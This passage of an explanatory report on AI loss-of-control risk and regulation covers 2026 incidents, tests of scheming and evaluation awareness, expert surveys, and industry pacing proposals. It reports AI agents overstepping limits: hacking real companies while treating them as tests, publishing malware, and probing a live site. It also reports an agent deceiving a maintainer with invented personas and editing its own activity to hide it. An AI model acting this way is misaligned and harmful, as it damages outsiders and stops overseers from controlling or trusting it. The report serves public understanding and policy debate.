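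OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators could not query the main model, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

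### Anthropic's breaches and the British test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag on a simulated network and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

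| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real and carried on | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure |
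| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | One compromised application |

Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that this objection didn't apply, partly because it took a system date in 2026 to show that the environment was staged.

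The earliest of these breaches dates to April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic looked in July. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had detected nothing. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on a third party's system after its attempts to abort had failed.

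The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found the clearest case of deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

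In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert human.

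Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 independent incidents. The rate of 10 in 122 also should not be applied to ordinary use. But the deception is significant because nobody had asked for it. In the laboratory studies that critics dismiss, researchers often build a situation that invites a model to lie. Here the model was trying to solve a network puzzle, and one way it found to do so was to lie to a stranger. AISI cannot yet say whether, or when, the agent reasoned as if the stranger were real.

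### Disclosures from September to November

Companies reported more cases once they began looking. In mid-September, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

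On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. His office claims the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office also alleges unauthorised access to government databases that hold sensitive health information. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint names Australian government sites. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

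Two days later OpenAI disclosed a near miss. An agent whose working memory had just been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Reports could have risen even if each agent had become safer, because far more people were looking for incidents after the Hugging Face attack and more agents are now in use.

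OpenAI's own tests caught a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public got the model. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The testing worked as it should, but the result suggests that the additional alignment training OpenAI announced in August had not yet fixed the fault. By November the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, though Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents. Anthropic put off training its next model until January 2027, but its chief executive said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

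### Tests of deception, and models that recognise tests

Unlike incidents, controlled tests let researchers vary one thing at a time. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often OpenAI models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases. Training it to reason about a written rule against such behaviour cut the rate to 0.4%, but part of that drop may reflect the models' awareness of being tested. The models often wrote in their chains of thought that they might be in a test, and they took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when they reduced it.

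Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Humans scored 0.92. Both studies used 2025 models, which are well behind today's.

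The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of this evidence by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February, before the incidents. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Events since then have confirmed the concern about autonomy, but they don't overturn the main judgement, because people regained control.

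Researchers feared that a model would behave well when it recognised a test, and then badly in the real world. In Anthropic's breaches, models instead attacked real companies because their reasoning treated the real world as a test. Either problem makes a test score a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test.

In an October experiment, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs. When the researchers moved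 the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently.

### Faulty tests or dangerous systems

Much of this looks like bad management of tests. Anthropic considers its breaches closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In OpenAI's case, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents also ran without the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later added the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. An employee of Hugging Face, the company attacked, who helped write its account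 of the incident concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported.

The argument for regulation doesn't depend on AI systems being malicious. The other explanations account for much of what happened, but not for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic seems to have become less sure of its own explanation. It told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in thezvi. Developers will keep testing new models without safeguards because they need to find out what the safeguards have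 to stop, so each new model will go through a period when it is least restrained and its developers know least about it.

Supporters of regulation add that if worse failures were coming, one would expect to see small, recoverable ones first. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". This is a fair reply to anyone who finds the recoveries reassuring, but small failures would also occur if the problem stayed small. Telling the two apart requires seeing whether failures become rarer or more serious as models improve, and so far the evidence conflicts. In Anthropic's breaches, only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, though six runs are too few to establish a pattern. But during the training of OpenAI's main model, severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent.

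Whether anyone lost control of AI in 2026 depends on the definition. Stuart Russell told an Indian conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The EU's definition arguably supports him, since for several days OpenAI was not directing agents that had taken over part of its infrastructure. The incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, however, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

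The incidents therefore support the fourth premise on detection but not on reversal. Anthropic did not notice its earliest breach for about three months, and OpenAI's own alarms did not alert it while its agents were inside another company. Reversal was easier, and neither OpenAI's nor AISI's account describes an agent resisting a shutdown. Outsiders bore some of the harm, consistent with the fifth premise, but the incidents provide little evidence about irreversible losses or about whether a company that slows down loses ground to rivals.

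These incidents and tests also don't show that AI will exceed people at most tasks, since hacking is a narrow skill. Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research bear more directly on that premise. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, had reported no sustained doubling.

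The best quotation for opponents of regulation comes from Anthropic, which rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating from "very low" in August, and the card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. The *Risk Report* argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

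METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method, according to thezvi. The review was light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The rating also covers only models that Anthropic has already built, whereas the case for regulation is mostly about later ones. And a legislator can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic puts the risk above or below one in a thousand.

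## What AI researchers believe and why they disagree

Nobody can test AI models that don't exist yet, so legislators rely on people who study AI, whose opinions vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

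### What the surveys asked and found

The most widely quoted figures come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round, conducted that October. The 2,778 researchers who responded were about 15% of those invited.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which each researcher was asked one of three questions about extinction. One was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years. It was 10% when the question was about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

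This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming the mechanism seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that the share of researchers who gave at least 10% also varied with the wording, from 38% to 51%.

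A fourth round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 of the 19,874 invited researchers (10%) replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates how far opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

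The spread of answers matters more than either average. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers in the newer survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Researchers do disagree about the size of the risk, but about three quarters of respondents put it at 1% or more, well above the one in 820 at which the rule causing a million deaths passed the earlier test. The comparison is rough because *p* in that test meant the risk without the rule, while researchers who gave low figures may have assumed that governments would step in.

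Despite agreement that the risk is real, the researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

In the newer survey, 51% of the people who answered one of the extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about its future than those who find the subject silly. The survey team tried to limit this bias in 2023 by paying participants and revealing little about the content in the invitation. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate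 the method because of misunderstandings. Her precautions make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule it out when nine in ten people don't reply.

The survey also probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because the team found researchers through publications at leading conferences and in one journal, where those companies now publish less. Some of these staff are much more worried than the median respondent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes estimates of 50% and 70% from one former and one current employee. The 70% estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

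Other groups of experts give very different answers:

- *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners viewed the technology's long-term impact favourably, compared with 56% of the experts whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed.
- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the extinction question to an audience at Harvard before a talk on the subject. The median answer was around 50%, but these people had chosen to attend, and the question asked about AI development that went "unimpeded".
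- In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. A person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about fake videos.

The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the definition included any harm costing more than $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cause that much damage. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, and 269 of the 272 had worked on it for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

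Even a careful survey can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23%. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the error after criticism.

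Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the general extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the same share of human answers in 2023. Politicians shouldn't count these as 241 more expert opinions because, according to Kauk, the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including the surveys themselves.

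All the AI Impacts data also predate the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and about 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is too small and informal to show a trend.

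### What happened when the two sides talked

Surveys can't show whether people disagree because they have never heard the other side's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023. In an earlier tournament, AI specialists had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had put it at 0.38%.

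Rosenberg and colleagues describe the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, questioned experts and argued with each other. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 100.

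The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. When the question counted a large fall in population or very low wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of severely harming humanity and the concerned group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and how badly. The experiment included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't measure how common either view is. But it does suggest that ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

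In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Field found that the experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

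Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That might help, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, so the link between knowledge and concern doesn't show which came first. The sceptics in the institute's experiment hardly changed their minds after spending weeks on the arguments.

### The researchers who want stronger limits

In May 2023 many prominent scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement was a single sentence and included no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how people who agree on little else could sign it. It shows that the concern was respectable by 2023, but not what the signatories wanted governments to do.

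Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, was one of them. In September 2026, the month of his briefing to Congress, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him on how it might happen, including through manipulation, engineered viruses or cyberattacks. Hinton became more worried in 2023 partly because identical copies of a digital model can pool everything each has learned, whereas one person learning chemistry doesn't pass that knowledge to anyone else automatically.

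Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries most about AI systems that take actions rather than only answer questions. In 2025 he founded an organisation to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, and could help monitor AI agents. Stuart Russell thinks the mistake is giving machines a fixed objective. He wants to build systems that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. Both think advanced AI could be safe, but only if developers build it differently from today's agents, which commercial pressure currently favours.

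Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow modern systems rather than design them, and so can't inspect what goals the systems will end up with. It also argues that nothing stops AI at the human level, and that a system able to rewrite itself may act on different goals from those training produced. Developers would have to get the goals right the first time, because a superintelligence that had turned against people would prevent them from trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no country should build one, and want an international ban.

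The argument is weakest where it moves from "developers can't inspect its goals" to "its goals will be fatal to everyone". The first claim has a lot of support, including from AI companies. The second requires nearly all the goals that training might produce to be deadly in a capable enough system, and Thorstad disputes claims of this kind. But the case for regulation doesn't need the probability of human extinction to be nearly as high as the book's title implies.

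### The sceptics

LeCun dismisses the risk for two main reasons. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world or plan well in it. In 2024 he said that people should find some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control a superintelligent one. He also thinks intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can build machines without it and make them safer by trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

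The events of 2026 have weakened parts of this case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models, and whatever abilities they lacked compared with a cat, they still carried out the attack. They showed no sign of seeking to dominate anyone. They broke in to get a passing mark, which is how Russell would have expected trouble to start. The comparison with jet engines is more persuasive, provided that the failures are small enough to learn from. LeCun's forecast about language models may still be right, but he is working on a different approach that he hopes will get further. His forecast is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI later, but not to expect it to be harmless.

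Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but not his opposition to regulation. He thinks human extinction is unlikely, partly because people are resourceful and spread across the world. He worries instead that criminals and governments will abuse AI systems and that companies are putting unreliable ones into widespread use. A system doesn't have to be highly intelligent to cause a disaster if someone has connected it to something important. In 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI needed a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs.

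Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to putting probabilities on existential risk, make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and changing how hospitals, courts and factories work. The last stage usually takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, so a better model doesn't transform the economy quickly.

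Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may reason very well but have no bank account, laboratory or authority to give orders. The scenario in which a machine with a badly chosen goal takes over the world assumes that people would give it great power before it had proved reliable with less. They think that companies have strong reasons not to do this, and that ordinary precautions, such as limited permissions, monitoring and human approval, can control systems whose goals nobody fully understands.

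Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should favour resilience over restriction. A government restricts AI by limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, and it makes society resilient by strengthening whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage. For example, better screening of DNA orders protects people from a bioterrorist whether or not a chatbot helped him, and from a model that a foreign company trained in secret. The two argue that restrictions are hard to enforce as models get cheaper, and that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies, which then become single points of failure. They do support some rules for developers, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

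The attack on Hugging Face both supports and challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face's own defenders contained it, which is an example of resilience. But OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, lacked the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take, and the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Resilience also helps little against a loss that nobody can recover from, although it makes such a loss less likely by blocking some of the routes to it.

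### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a working paper on recursive self-improvement, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper points out that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. If AI systems could do that work, companies could run enough copies to do the work of millions more researchers, and the copies might then design better successors.

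Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends largely on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI researchers' productivity doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive, and feeding that gain back into research multiplies their productivity by a further 4.8 or so. If *r* is 0.5, the factors are about 1.4 and then 1.2, and the acceleration fades. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026) reports that the paper draws on historical estimates of *r* of about 1.2 to 1.9. If such returns held after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

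These conditions are far from certain, as the 22 authors acknowledge. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*, they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, and discuss obstacles such as limited computing power, the time it takes to train a model, and tasks that are hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested one such obstacle by giving AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Before the experiment, seven of the twelve coauthors surveyed had expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement.

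The philosopher Toby Ord shows mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth from the feedback loop can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time for each trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. If each new generation of models takes months to train, progress could still accelerate dramatically, but not without limit. The distinction matters less to regulators than to mathematicians, because most legislatures need more than five weeks to hold a hearing.

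Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) lists the paper's proposals. Companies would report how much of their research they had automated, possibly with independent inspectors working on site, as nuclear inspectors do at American power stations. Governments would develop ways to slow an intelligence explosion, such as stopping particular research jobs in data centres, and prepare emergency plans. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't endorsed the proposals. Most of them would be useful even to someone who doubts an explosion will happen, since the reporting would help show whether one had begun.

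### What they disagree about

Researchers disagree partly about how fast AI will advance. In AI Impacts' latest survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. Hinton thinks in terms of a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect several decades of gradual adoption. Slow change would give people time to find and fix faults, so someone who changed their mind about speed would probably also change their estimate of the risk. The most direct evidence about speed is progress in automating AI research, and it is arriving quickly.

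People who want stronger limits on AI disagree about alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to fail with fatal results, while Russell and Bengio think a different design could work. LeCun considers alignment an ordinary engineering problem that a different design will solve. Better experiments could narrow this disagreement, for example by showing whether dangerous behaviour shrinks or grows as models become more capable. But experiments on today's models can't settle how a much more capable model would behave.

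The disagreement over how AI would gain power may matter most for policy. Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent system would gain power on its own, by persuading people or breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and the physical world would hold it back unless people gave up control. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are already giving up control, by delegating even decisions about whom to kill in war. Governments can regulate how people use AI if it gains power only when people hand it over, but rules that apply only once a model is in use come too late if a system can take power itself.

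The disagreement about evidence is the hardest of these to resolve. Sceptics tend to want a track record or a tested theory before they accept a large probability of catastrophe, and a catastrophe without precedent has neither. People who are more worried accept arguments about incentives and analogies with other powerful technologies, and think developers should have to prove their systems safe. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to get round this by asking both groups which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

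## What company leaders say, ask for and do

A handful of executives decide how fast frontier AI develops, and several of them now say it is developing too fast. They risk little by saying this, so readers can better judge the warnings by comparing them with the rules these executives ask governments for and with what their own companies do.

### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and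 Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures.

The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow AI down, but did not say whether anyone should use them yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said in its statement that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An executive could therefore sign the letter in July and release a stronger model in August without contradiction.

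Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why so many company leaders would call for a slowdown but not slow down themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Someone who sincerely fears losing control of AI may therefore keep building it, so a company's decision to keep racing is weak evidence that its leaders don't believe their own warnings.

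When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build models that can improve themselves, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*. His post about resigning spread widely, and within days the heads of both companies had made new proposals.

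### Amodei's plan

Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", AP reported. The rules he asks for have become stricter within a few months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mainly asked for requirements beyond those already in place in California and New York, such as regular risk reports and published reviews by independent evaluators. The same month, the company called for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz. By September, Amodei wanted companies to go ahead and slow down.

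Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning about every company, including his own. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

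He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks another year or two of studying them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

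His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
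2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

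Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step also makes the others more credible, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But their positions differed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, which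 is about models that companies use internally to build better ones.

On 30 November he turned the plan into proposals for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what companies at or near the frontier would have to do:

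- assess the risks when they start training a new model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit to tests and audits by a government agency or an approved third party, with the authorities able to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
- admit embedded evaluators;
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation;
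- meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability.

The waiting period is the newest idea and the one aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. People would have two or three months to study each model before it helped build its successor, though the company could use it for safety work in the meantime. Someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, and when safety has improved enough for a company to go further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei leaves the capability thresholds to a qualified agency and doesn't suggest any values for them.

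Greg Casar, the House Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He complains that companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, haven't given them the full access an employee has. He also expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy a law without revealing much, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another for its own use.

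### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out its own 14-day waiting period between the end of a new frontier model's training and the model's use in research on more capable successors.

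Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is less impressive, since he wants Congress to require one four to six times as long. He also describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments it may not keep. The company still released a new product, Claude Fable 5.2, in November and sold shares to the public for the first time on the 19th.

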